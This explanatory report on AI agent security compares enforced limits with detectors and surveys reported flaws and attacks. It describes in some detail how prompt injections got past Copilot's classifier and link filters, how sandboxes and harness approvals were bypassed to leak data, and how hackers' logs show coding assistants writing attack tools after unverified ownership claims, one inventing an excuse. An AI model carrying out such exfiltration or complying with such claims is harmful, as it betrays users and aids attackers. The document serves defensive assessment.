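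Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to limit. An email tool has a named recipient that a policy can check, but a click's effect depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a program with branches for the different things the screen might show. An attacker can't add actions to that program, but a misleading screen can make the quarantined model give a false report, which sends the program down a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks, and neither stopped this reliably.

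The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. It kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. With only one attempt, it kept 28%.

Every design of this kind also depends on the software that enforces the limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists its assumptions, including that an attacker can't compromise that software, forge signatures or operate across sessions. An attacker might violate the last assumption by planting text that an assistant saves and reads again in a later session.

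### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler limit that a developer can apply without building an interpreter. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

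An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as approval by a person or another reliable check. The firm's assistant has all three, because it reads suppliers' contracts, searches private files and sends email. The firm could accept documents only from trusted authors, summarise contracts in a session with no access to private data, or have employees approve each email.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on a security weblog, welcomed the rule as a hard boundary and criticised developers who still claimed they could fix prompt injection. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, called the rule a good starting point but objected that it either limits what an agent can do or shifts the burden to users.

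Meta accepts part of this criticism. It warns that users may approve requests without thinking, and that human approval doesn't suit agents that work in the background. It also says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in a reply.

### The case for enforced limits

Some security researchers think detectors, such as guard classifiers, should never be a system's security boundary. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues argue that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce limits outside it. They cite the repeated defeats of learned defences for image classifiers and language models. A detector that misses 1% of attempts will probably let a persistent attacker through eventually. By contrast, a rule against emailing unlisted addresses blocks every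 such email, however many times the attacker tries, as long as the software checks every email and the attacker can't change the list.

A developer can also read such a rule and check the software against it. Tightening the rule can't allow anything it already excluded, whereas retraining a classifier might. The rule works the same way whether an attack, a mistake or the model's own aims led to the action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

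Christodorescu and colleagues accept that detectors and safety training can reduce the number of successful attacks. They don't want developers to abandon either, but they say that security mustn't rely on them alone.

### The case for detectors

The strict limits in these experiments kept agents from doing much of their work. An agent often has to act on what it reads. For example, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a tool's documentation has to influence an agent that is learning to use the tool. A firm whose agents complete half as many tasks under the policies may turn them off, leaving only the planning restrictions and any detectors it had installed.

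Enforced limits also require rules that software can apply. "Email only these addresses" is such a rule, but "don't share sensitive data" isn't until someone defines "sensitive". Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that the meanings of "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context, and that formal policy languages can't express them. A language model could translate the instruction into a precise rule, but the software would then enforce any mistake in the translation. The researchers consider checking such translations an unsolved problem.

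CaMeL also trusts the user, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks. If someone asks a model how to make a weapon, the answer itself is harmful, and the model can give it without using any tools.

The enforcing software can fail too, as when OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions through a shared package service. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that enforcement was incomplete, because the enforcing software let the service make outside requests for the agents. That seems right, but a developer who believes the enforcement is complete may be mistaken in the same way.

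### Which harms each can address

Much of the disagreement depends on which harm a developer wants to prevent.

| Harm | Enforced limits | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant emails the price list when asked only for a summary | A fixed plan excludes the action | May notice the hidden instruction or the unusual email |
| The assistant sends the summary to an address the attacker supplied | A policy can refuse untrusted addresses, but also blocks some honest requests | May notice a suspicious address |
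| The assistant pays a false invoice that the user asked it to pay | Can cap the amount or require approval, but can't recognise the fraud | May notice signs of fraud |
| The assistant gives a false summary of a contract | Can't judge whether the text is true | May notice, especially if they can read the contract |
| The model explains how to make a weapon | Can't stop the answer if the model may answer freely | Can block the request or the answer |

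Enforced limits have a clear advantage for the first harm because the rule is easy to state and the software can check every action. For the last harm, developers have to rely on detectors and the model's own training, unless they restrict the model to a narrow set of answers. The payment and the false summary are harder because the user may have requested exactly that action and that recipient.

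A firm that uses both must also decide what a detector's approval can do. If the detector can only block actions that the rules already allow, its mistakes can't give the agent new permissions. If its approval lets the system treat untrusted data as trusted, or replaces an employee's confirmation, the guarantee for that action is only as strong as the detector. Meta is researching whether oversight agents could provide some of the approvals its rule requires, which would give a detector this second role.

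## Flaws and attacks reported in deployed AI products

Companies have built both detectors and enforced limits into products that millions of people use, and researchers have bypassed some of each. Their reports prove that an attack was possible, but usually not that a criminal ever used it. Incident reports describe attacks on real victims, though investigators often have to reconstruct the attacks from the traces the attacker left. Surveys and reviews by practitioners cover many products, but they omit anything the practitioners didn't notice or didn't want to publish.

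### An email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a critical flaw in it, publicly recorded as CVE-2025-32711. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and called it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing a prompt injection. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with private material, follow the email's instructions and leak some of that material to the outsider. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

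Microsoft used a classifier to check incoming text for prompt injections. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its replies, and the page that displayed the replies loaded images only from approved addresses. Aim Security got its email past the classifier by wording it as advice to a human reader and never mentioning an AI system. It then wrote its links in a less common form that Copilot failed to remove. The approved addresses included Microsoft services that would fetch other addresses on request, so when the page tried to load an image, it sent the private data through one of those services to the researchers.

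Aim Security got past Copilot's trained classifier, link filter and browser rule by studying each defence and combining separate tricks in one email, much as McKenzie and colleagues did against their pipeline. The three defences have little in common, so they probably share few accidental weaknesses, but that didn't stop an attack designed to beat all of them. The last trick resembles how OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions, because in both cases an approved service made the outside request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

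### Coding agents and their harnesses

Many software projects use AI agents to handle bug reports and proposed changes. The agent reads the submitted text, runs commands to investigate and posts its findings on the project's public page. Anyone with an account can submit text, and the agent may run on a machine that holds passwords and access keys.

According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, attacked agents of this sort from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the vendors' own projects and default settings. Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets because the harness approved a command that looked safe, then published the command's output by default. Either rule would have been reasonable alone, but together they let a stranger make the agent read a secret and post it in public.

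Several times, Anthropic patched the flaw and Meged found another way to get the same result. Meged says the patches weren't careless, and that each one fixed the flaw he had reported. But each also showed him where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe actions, so he knew where to look next. The final version of his attack contacted no outside server, wrote no files and left no logs, so a defender watching for those signs would have missed it. Anthropic paid him a bounty in each round. He thinks paying for bugs one at a time can lead a company to consider a problem solved when the design behind it hasn't changed.

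Google's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), reproduced in the public software-flaw database OSV, describes two flaws in Gemini CLI, the assistant that Trail of Bits attacked with a scaled picture. One was that when Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it trusted whatever folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. If the folder contained a change proposed by a stranger, that change could include settings that ran code on the machine. The attacker doesn't need to fool the model, so safer training wouldn't prevent this attack.

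The other fault involved prompt injection. An operator could list the few commands that Gemini CLI was allowed to run. But in a mode that approves tool calls without asking, the program ignored the details of the list, so allowing one harmless command allowed any command. An operator who had read the documentation and written a strict list would have had good reason to believe the restrictions worked.

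Google gave the advisory the maximum severity score of 10 and fixed both faults in version 0.39.1. The new version loads a folder's settings only after the operator has marked the folder as trusted, and it applies the command list in automatic mode too. Google warned that these changes would break some existing workflows and that some might fail silently. An operator could mark a folder as trusted just to get a workflow running again, which would bring back part of the risk.

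OpenAI's Codex CLI runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that protects a list of important files. Meged found that when several stages of a workflow share a workspace, a later stage may trust something an earlier one wrote there. The sandbox can protect only the locations its designers thought to list.

Meged recommends that a harness check data again when it uses the data, because an earlier approval may no longer make sense by then. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless if the output stays on the machine, but not if the next stage publishes it. CaMeL's source labels are one way to make this second check. Most of this account comes from Meged, whose employer sells automated security testing, but Google's advisory confirms the faults in its product and credits him and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

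A harness can also accept approval that came from a program instead of the user. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, waits for the user to click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found the assistant never checked whether the click was real. Another browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Meta's Rule of Two relies on human approval, which offers little protection if other software can fake it.

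### Lockdown Mode and the page preview

OpenAI took a stricter approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive information. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company launched it for enterprise customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but it doesn't try to keep prompt injections away from the model. Hidden instructions can therefore still distort an answer, but they shouldn't be able to send data out.

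Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) describes a setting that limits ChatGPT's browsing to saved copies of web pages and stops it from downloading files or using live connections to other services. The setting also turns off the research and agent modes. It doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so someone who used both would have the protection only in ChatGPT.

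Willison (2026) liked the design because it is enforced by fixed rules rather than by an AI model that an attacker could persuade. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data.

In November 2026, the security company Check Point described a way to bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). When ChatGPT writes a web page, it can show a preview in the conversation. The preview runs in a sandbox that keeps the page from accessing the user's ChatGPT data or contacting outside sites without consent. OpenAI's code also intercepted the page's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox permitted new windows and its restrictions didn't apply inside them. Check Point found a way to open a window that OpenAI's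 code didn't intercept. From there, a page could send the user's messages to an attacker's server while Lockdown Mode was on.

The attacker first had to get malicious content into the conversation, for example through a shared chat or a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and publish. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that the older desktop application, ChatGPT Classic, then opened the window without any action by the user. The window could also show a fake ChatGPT update, but the user would still have had to click to download the malware.

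On 18 September, OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions that had made the attack possible, and Check Point confirmed that its technique no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its own servers. Removing the permissions was a better repair than blocking one more way of opening a window, because other ways may exist.

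The bypass doesn't refute the case for enforced limits, because no prompt made Lockdown Mode relax a rule and the features it turned off stayed off. OpenAI had blocked the obvious ways for data to get out but missed one in the display. A week before Check Point's report, the company Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same preview, which let an attacker take over the account of anyone who opened a shared chat and clicked on the preview once. Two separate discoveries suggest that the preview had received less scrutiny than the rest of ChatGPT, or perhaps only that researchers had started to look there.

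Check Point had found a similar gap in March. ChatGPT runs some code in an isolated environment, and Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a single malicious prompt could send a user's messages and uploaded files from there to the internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *Check Point Research Reveals ChatGPT Data Exfiltration Flaw*, the data could leave through DNS, the system computers use to look up website addresses. The environment blocked direct connections to outside sites but allowed DNS lookups, which can carry a little data in the name being looked up. OpenAI has since closed this channel too.

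### Ordinary faults beneath an agent

Some flaws in AI products are old kinds of software fault. LangGraph is an open-source framework for building agents that save their progress between steps. Check Point found that a user's input could alter the database query that retrieved this saved progress. Because LangGraph also decoded the saved data unsafely, an attacker could combine the two faults to run code on the server. Express Computer reports that such an attacker could reach the agent's credentials, past conversations and connected databases. The faults affected only firms that ran LangGraph on their own servers, used particular databases and let users reach the vulnerable function. LangGraph's developers have fixed the faults.

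Software that runs AI models has had similar problems. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes a fault that Oligo Security found in several programs. They accepted data over the network without checking who had sent it, then decoded it in a way that could run code hidden in the data. Meta fixed the fault in its framework in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly identical code in programs from Nvidia, Microsoft and Modular, and in two popular open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang. In at least a few cases, developers had copied the code directly from another project.

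Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes even though they worked independently. Shared faults are much less surprising when programmers reuse each other's code. A firm that ran two of these serving programs for extra safety could have had the same vulnerability in both. A year after Meta's fix, SGLang was still only partly fixed and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve had not been fixed.

### A medical imaging tool as the way in

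None of the reports described so far includes a victim, but in September 2026 attackers broke into a university's server through MONAI Label, an open-source program that researchers use to label medical scans and train models on them. The attackers ran AI agents on Cairn, an open-source framework for automated security testing, and gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities outside mainland China. The goal was to get a command line on the target's machines, and the agents chose their own methods.

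Amazon's security team could reconstruct the attack because the operator had left Cairn's control panel on the internet without a password. The panel held the operator's instructions and a history of what the agents had tried, much of which had failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on one university's database server, according to Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026), but couldn't take it over even though it accepted connections without a password. They also collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers, then tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations over six hours. None worked, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026).

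Attackers' AI agents took about 11 minutes to go from exploring MONAI Label, a medical-imaging program, to writing files on its server. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) explains that the program stored uploads under names supplied by the sender, without checking that the files stayed inside its storage folder. Its login is off by default, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could exploit this. In a later session, the agents used the flaw to gain full control of the machine.

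The agents used a research tool as a way into the university's computers after attacks on more obvious targets had failed. The attack didn't involve the scans or the models trained on them. Even a perfectly robust image classifier wouldn't have helped, because the agents never sent it an image to classify.

Amazon links the attackers to China with moderate confidence. It believes they also broke into a second university through the same flaw, but hasn't confirmed this. It reported no theft of scans or patient data. MONAI Label's developers fixed the source code on 19 October but still hadn't released a version with the fix by 21 November, so administrators had to protect their servers in other ways, such as turning on the login and blocking outside access.

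Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to report real attacks that used Cairn. Help Net Security summarises the other three reports, from Gambit Security, NorForge and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42.

| Reported by | Targets | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Gambit Security | Online retailers | At least 27 companies broken into and over 600,000 card records stolen, with Cairn and two other AI tools |
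| NorForge | Mostly American, Japanese and Australian | Over 1,100 attack projects by the largest group; about one task in ten reached its goal |
| Unit 42 | Semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations | 25 operations, 10 of which succeeded |
| Amazon | East Asian universities | One server confirmed and one more suspected |

Two of these reports count failures as well as successes, which is rare. Their rates are still weak evidence about AI products, because few of the victims seem to have been attacked through one, and the records come from attackers who left their own servers open. More careful attackers might do better. In Unit 42's cases, the agents mostly used weak passwords, login bypasses and old flaws that the victims hadn't patched.

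The MONAI Label case also suggests that obscure routes are less likely to stay unused when the attackers are agents. A person might have given up after 16 hours on one database server, but agents can keep going for days at little cost. Defenders therefore have less reason to hope that attackers will lose interest before finding the easiest way in.

### An altered release of a coding assistant

Attackers can also tamper with AI software before users install it. In July 2025, someone used an access token with excessive permissions to add material to the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The material included instructions telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's release process then packaged it in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor.

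Amazon said that a syntax error in the intruder's code kept it from running and that no customer lost anything. It withdrew the release and replaced it with a clean one. A filter on messages or documents could not have stopped this attack, because the instructions arrived as part of the assistant itself. The defenses on that route were the token's permissions and the checks before release, and neither stopped the intruder.

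### What attackers typed

Criminals also use unmodified AI products by persuading the model to help them. Coding assistants keep logs of what their users type, and some hackers accidentally exposed theirs online. In August 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos published a study of such logs, *Keep going bro, you've got this*. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the logs came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

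Talos found that users usually just said they were allowed to do what they were asking, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encodings or tricks. Some users claimed to own the target computers, and others described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty hunt. A few split a task across several sessions or wrote standing permissions into files that the assistant read. One group built a platform that described hostile actions with neutral verbs, so its agents received requests that looked innocent.

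In one log, a user asked for software to test a home network against floods of traffic, and the model wrote it. The model began to object only when later requests made the real purpose clear. By then the user had a working tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to run it on. The model's continued objections made it harder for the user to get repairs and improvements.

Another user wanted to send bulk email to addresses from several unrelated collections. The model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but reversed its judgement when the user said the recipients were former members of his own website. It also invented a reason why the collections had other companies' names.

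These users got past the model's training by making a claim the model couldn't check. An honest security tester and a criminal can type the same sentence about owning a server, so training the model against cleverer jailbreaks wouldn't help, and refusing everyone who makes the claim would shut out the testers. Talos considers this the main difficulty for safeguards on such work. A product could ask for evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the user controls the server, but the assistants in these logs mostly accepted the claim without it.

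Talos's logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, who may be less likely to use elaborate methods such as UK AISI's automated attack on a classifier. Programming requests are also easier to justify than the weapons questions in Anthropic's bounty tests. Simple claims could therefore work in most of the logs and still fail against a system with strong classifiers and a narrower subject to guard. A refusal also doesn't always end the attempt, as one user in the logs switched to an uncensored model and finished the task.

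### What practitioners report

Security staff described simple attacks before most of these products existed. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared academic research on adversarial examples with evidence from companies. In one case, phishing pages got past a commercial system that recognised such pages by their appearance. The pages used crude changes, such as blurred or cropped logos, rather than the calculated changes that researchers studied. The paper covers the classifiers of its time, so it is relevant here mainly as an early warning that researchers and criminals were working on different problems.

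A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), found that the attacks researchers study could all apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assumed access to information attackers seldom have in practice. A company may learn little about its likely attackers from an attack that needs such information, but ignoring the attack would be unwise because insiders may have the information or it may leak.

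*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, a group of employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues advise testers to start from what a system can do and where people use it, and they found that simple methods often work as well as or better than gradient-based attacks. In one operation, a model that refused a typed request complied when the testers put the text in a picture. In another, an AI product that processed videos used an outdated version of a common video program, so a specially made file could make the server send requests into the company's internal network.

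Both operations resemble flaws that outside researchers have disclosed, which is some evidence that those disclosures aren't unusual cases. Microsoft's team had inside access and a list of products to examine, so publicity had less influence on what it looked at. However, it tested only one company's products and published selected examples. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 products had a serious flaw, or how many of the flaws were outside the model.

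### Flaws without a total

Public disclosures also don't show how often AI products contain flaws like these. A hundred disclosures could come from testing a hundred products or ten thousand, and researchers rarely publish how many products they examined without finding anything.

The reported flaws also depend on which products researchers choose to study. Check Point Research's *AI Research*, a list of the company's publications, includes another leak in ChatGPT from September 2026, this time between users' accounts. Alexey Bukhteyev found both this leak and the Lockdown Mode bypass. ChatGPT may have more of these flaws than its rivals, but it is also the best-known assistant, and someone who already knows how its sandboxes work will find the next flaw more easily.

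Many of those who report these flaws also sell defences. After the March leak, *When AI Trust Breaks*, from the security vendor Check Point, concluded that AI "requires an independent security layer on top". The technical finding can be correct even if the advice serves the company's interests, and OpenAI did fix the leak. But companies that sell defences have less reason to publicise flaws their products couldn't have prevented, so the published cases may favour the kinds of solution they sell.

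In July 2026, Rein Security claimed that it could run code behind a major retailer's shopping assistant. It said that a filter checked the assistant's chat box thoroughly but could be bypassed through the ordinary search field. The claim is plausible, since OpenAI's input classifier missed harmful requests in pictures for a similar reason. However, outsiders can't check it, because SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* gives only Rein's account and Rein withheld the retailer's name. Rein argues in the same report that filters around a model aren't enough and that firms need to monitor what their agents do.

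Severity scores don't supply the missing total either, because they rate how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow. Gemini CLI's faults scored 10 and MONAI Label's flaw scored 9.8, but MONAI Label had at least one confirmed victim, while Google's advisory on Gemini CLI mentions none. The difference is partly luck, because Amazon learned of the university attack only when the operator forgot to set a password.

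## How to assess coverage across interacting components

To learn how well its own assistant would resist an attack, a firm has to identify the routes an attack could take through the assistant and the layers each route meets, and then have people attack the whole system. It can't learn this from a list of other companies' flaws. Seven steps cover most of the work.

1. List every component and channel, including the defences, logs and update paths.
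2. Trace the routes from each inward channel to each harm.
3. For each route, mark the layers it meets and the kinds of attack that testers have tried on each layer.
4. Have testers who adapt to the defences attack the assembled system.
5. Assume that each layer has failed, in turn, and measure what the others still stop.
6. Record what each layer adds to the rest, and how many honest requests the whole system refuses.
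7. Repeat the tests after every change.

### A map of the company assistant

A firm listing its components is likely to forget those that nobody thinks of as part of the assistant. The request log keeps copies of messages, documents and replies, so it may well contain the price list. The input classifier should be listed as a target as well as a defence, because its block notices give information to whoever typed the message. The web tool can carry data out as well as in, since the address of a page can include data that reaches the owner of the site. The suppliers of the model, the classifiers and the serving software send updates, which never pass through the message box.

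The table shows eight routes to two harms, a leaked price list and a threatening letter drafted by the assistant. Where a layer is on a route, its cell lists the attacks testers have tried on it there. An empty cell means nobody has tested the layer on that route, so its miss rate there is unknown and the route may not be safe.

| Route | Input classifier | Model's training | Tool gate | Output classifier |
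|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request, then an email with the price list | Known jailbreaks | Known jailbreaks | Unlisted addresses | Not on route |
| Hidden text in a contract, then an email with the price list | Not on route | | Unlisted addresses | Not on route |
| Hidden text in a web page, then a web request that carries the price list | Not on route | | | Not on route |
| Hidden text in a contract, then an image link that carries the price list | Not on route | | Not on route | |
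| Typed request, then a threatening letter | Known jailbreaks | Known jailbreaks | Not on route | Threats in English |
| Retrained model, then a threatening letter | | Removed by the attack | Not on route | |
| Insider copies the price list from the request log | Not on route | Not on route | Not on route | Not on route |
| Altered software update, then either harm | Not on route | Not on route | Not on route | Not on route |

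The routes pass through layers at 15 points. Testers have covered seven of these points and have not tested another seven. At the last one, the attack removes the layer. A firm that looked only at typed requests would see six tested layers and no gaps.

The gate's cell for web requests is empty even though engineers have tested the gate on emails, because a rule about email addresses may not apply to web addresses. Both classifiers' cells for the retraining route are also empty, since an attacker who retrains the model could also teach it a code that is new to both classifiers. The last two routes pass through none of the four layers. Passwords on the log and checks on updates may protect them, so the firm should add a column for each of these defences and test it too.

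### Trees, graphs and surface scores

Security engineers often trace routes with an *attack tree*. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the branches below it are either alternatives or steps that are all required. If the engineers estimate the effort each step takes, they can add up the effort on each branch and find the alternative that takes the least. Suppose an attacker needs four hours to write a hidden instruction that the model follows, 20 hours to get an email past the gate, and three hours to get the price list out through an image link. The email branch takes 24 hours and the image branch takes seven, so the attacker can reach the goal in seven hours, even if the gate becomes ten times harder to beat.

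An attack tree treats its branches as separate, although one hidden instruction might work for two of them. It also can't easily show an attacker who learns from a refusal and tries again. An *attack graph* can represent both. Each point on the graph is a situation, such as the attacker's text having reached the model, and each arrow is an action that leads to another situation or back to an earlier one. But graphs grow quickly. If 20 facts about a system can each be true or false, there are more than a million possible situations. Trees and graphs also usually treat a step as possible or impossible, or give it a single cost, whereas a model may follow an instruction in one wording and ignore it in another.

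A firm choosing between two products may prefer a score. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, proposed measuring the resources an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out of it. They grouped these into methods (functions that outsiders can call), channels such as network connections, and stored data. Each resource's contribution to the total is the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to use it. Suppose the firm gives document upload a damage score of 3 and an effort score of 1, and gives the fine-tuning interface 5 for both. Upload then adds 3 to the total and fine-tuning adds 1.

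Manadhata and Wing suggest that buyers use such measurements to compare alternative software. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) turns the ratio of damage to effort into a score between 0 and 1.

Surface scores help reveal when a product has gained a new way in, but they don't measure whether a resource has a flaw or how resources interact. Copilot's approved image addresses would have looked like a small addition to its surface, yet one of them let data out because the service behind it fetched other addresses. A guard classifier might stop most attacks, but adding one could raise the score because its block notices are another way for data to get out.

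### Catalogues of known attacks

To fill in the table's cells, testers need a list of attacks to try. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It groups them by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting access or taking data out, and includes case studies of incidents and research demonstrations. Testers can check which of these stages the table leaves out.

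NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition added an index with a code for each attack, which NIST expects companies to use in products that check compliance. The firm could write these codes in its table. For example, NISTAML.018 is prompt injection by the user, and NISTAML.015 is prompt injection through content the model reads.

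The company can also use the taxonomy to find a harm missing from its table. Neither harm listed there covers the taxonomy's category of attacks on availability, in which hidden text instructs a model to carry out a slow task before answering, or never to use its search tool. The taxonomy also includes an email that makes an assistant send similar emails to all the user's contacts, so the company should consider routes from its own assistant to other people's.

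Recording only an attack's code can make coverage look better than it is. A tester who tried ten hidden instructions in English contracts could truthfully write NISTAML.015 in a cell, although the same code also covers instructions in pictures, web pages and other languages. Each entry should also give the format, the language and the attacker's budget.

Catalogues are also always somewhat out of date. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 kinds of attack and six kinds of accidental failure, and Microsoft used the list to write threat models for its machine learning systems. The 11 attacks do not include instructions hidden in documents, which are now the main concern on three of the company's routes. Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that their list might be incomplete, and Vassilev and colleagues say the same of theirs.

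In seven of the older list's 11 attacks, the attacker sends queries as any user could and breaks no ordinary access rule. Security software that looks only for unauthorised access would miss all seven.

### Attacking the assembled system

After marking the gaps, the firm needs people to attack the complete assistant, because testing each layer separately doesn't predict how the layers will perform together. Evtimov and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers know the defences and adapt to them. They found that designers of machine learning systems preferred to rely on secrecy. Secrecy makes attacks harder, but even well-guarded details can leak. They also say a system's designers shouldn't be the only people who evaluate its security.

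Testers should know which layer blocked each attempt, even if real attackers wouldn't. Staged attacks depend on that information, and with it a small team can find in days what an outsider might need months to find.

Tests should also give the layers exactly the input they would get in normal use. Yang gave a judge from DeepSeek 87 dangerous cloud-computing actions. It blocked all 87 when it saw a description written by a person, but failed to block seven without one. Many of the descriptions in the test data hinted at the danger, and a gate in a real product wouldn't get those hints.

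Testers should report how long they worked, how many attempts they made, what they knew, and which goals they pursued. Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try seriously to break it, but acknowledge that this is difficult and slow.

### Taking layers away

Attacking the whole system gives a success rate but doesn't show which layer the result depends on. The firm can find out by switching off one layer at a time and attacking again. The table applies this method to the numbers from the earlier two-route calculation, in which the gate stopped 80% of the attempts that reached it. Each figure is the share of attacks that succeed.

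| Layers removed | Typed requests | Uploaded documents | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 12% | 12% |
| Input classifier | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Model's training | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Tool gate | 5.5% | 60% | 60% |
| Input classifier and model's training | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The assistant depends mostly on the gate. If it failed, an attacker who could choose the route would succeed five times as often.

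The last row is a reason to also test with pairs of layers removed. On typed requests, the classifier and the model's training stop many of the same attacks, so removing either one raises the success rate only from 1.1% to 2%, while removing both raises it to 20%. A firm that removed layers only one at a time might decide that neither mattered much, and a single new jailbreak might then defeat both.

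Testers have to search for new attacks each time they remove a layer. If they only rerun the attacks they prepared for the full system, they will miss those that seemed pointless while that layer was in place.

A firm that buys its model from a supplier can't switch off the model's training, but it can get the same information about the gate by writing harmful tool calls and sending them to the gate, as if an attacker already controlled the model. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that an attacker does control the model.

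### What each layer adds, and what it refuses

The same tests help the firm decide which layer to buy next. Yang added a fourth layer to each group of three judges and counted referrals as misses. Adding another judge caught a total of 22 dangerous actions that the groups had missed, while adding the rule layer caught 86. Yang therefore recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the whole stack. The effective number of layers can help the firm choose, but the firm still needs to measure the stack.

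The firm also has to count the honest requests that the complete assistant refuses, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused many that no single safeguard had. It should use its own employees' requests for this count if it can, because the thresholds that Alotaibi and Ahmed set for their filters and probes to block 1% of a collection of general instructions blocked a different share of other harmless text.

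Vassilev and colleagues want developers to judge a defence on security, accuracy and other qualities together, instead of testing each separately. If a new filter halves successful attacks but doubles refusals, the firm can't tell from those numbers alone whether the filter is an improvement. The firm also has to decide how much a leaked price list would cost compared with a day of blocked work.

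### When something changes

A test result applies only to the version of the system that the testers attacked. If the firm adds a tool, accepts a new file type, rewrites the system prompt or switches to a new model, some of the filled cells in its table count as untested again.

A supplier can switch models without telling the firm, as happened to Yang, so the firm should record which model answers each request.

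Recording the version isn't enough either. Yang's records include two test runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. It wrongly blocked six of 379 harmless actions in one run and 76 in the other. The instructions, the batch size and the way the software delivered the actions all changed between the runs, and Yang's data can't separate their effects. The overlap between judges changed much less. A firm that moved a tested judge into different software could find that it blocked many more honest requests, even with the same model.

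Repairs can also be slow. Evtimov and colleagues found systems that stored one model's outputs for later processing. When engineers improved the model, they had to keep the old version running until the new one had produced enough data, so known flaws lasted a long time. They found it easier to leave the main model alone and surround it with separate defences, which engineers could update quickly when a new attack appeared.

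### How much effort an attack takes

Engineers also estimate an attack's *work factor*, the effort it takes relative to the attacker's resources and potential gain. Evtimov and colleagues, who trace this idea to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, recommend defences that add little work for the defender and much more for the attacker. For example, an attacker who can send a picture file directly to a vision system can replace the whole picture, but one who has to fool a camera needs a physical object or a projector. In video, such objects often fooled the model in only some frames, and a system could treat that inconsistency as a warning.

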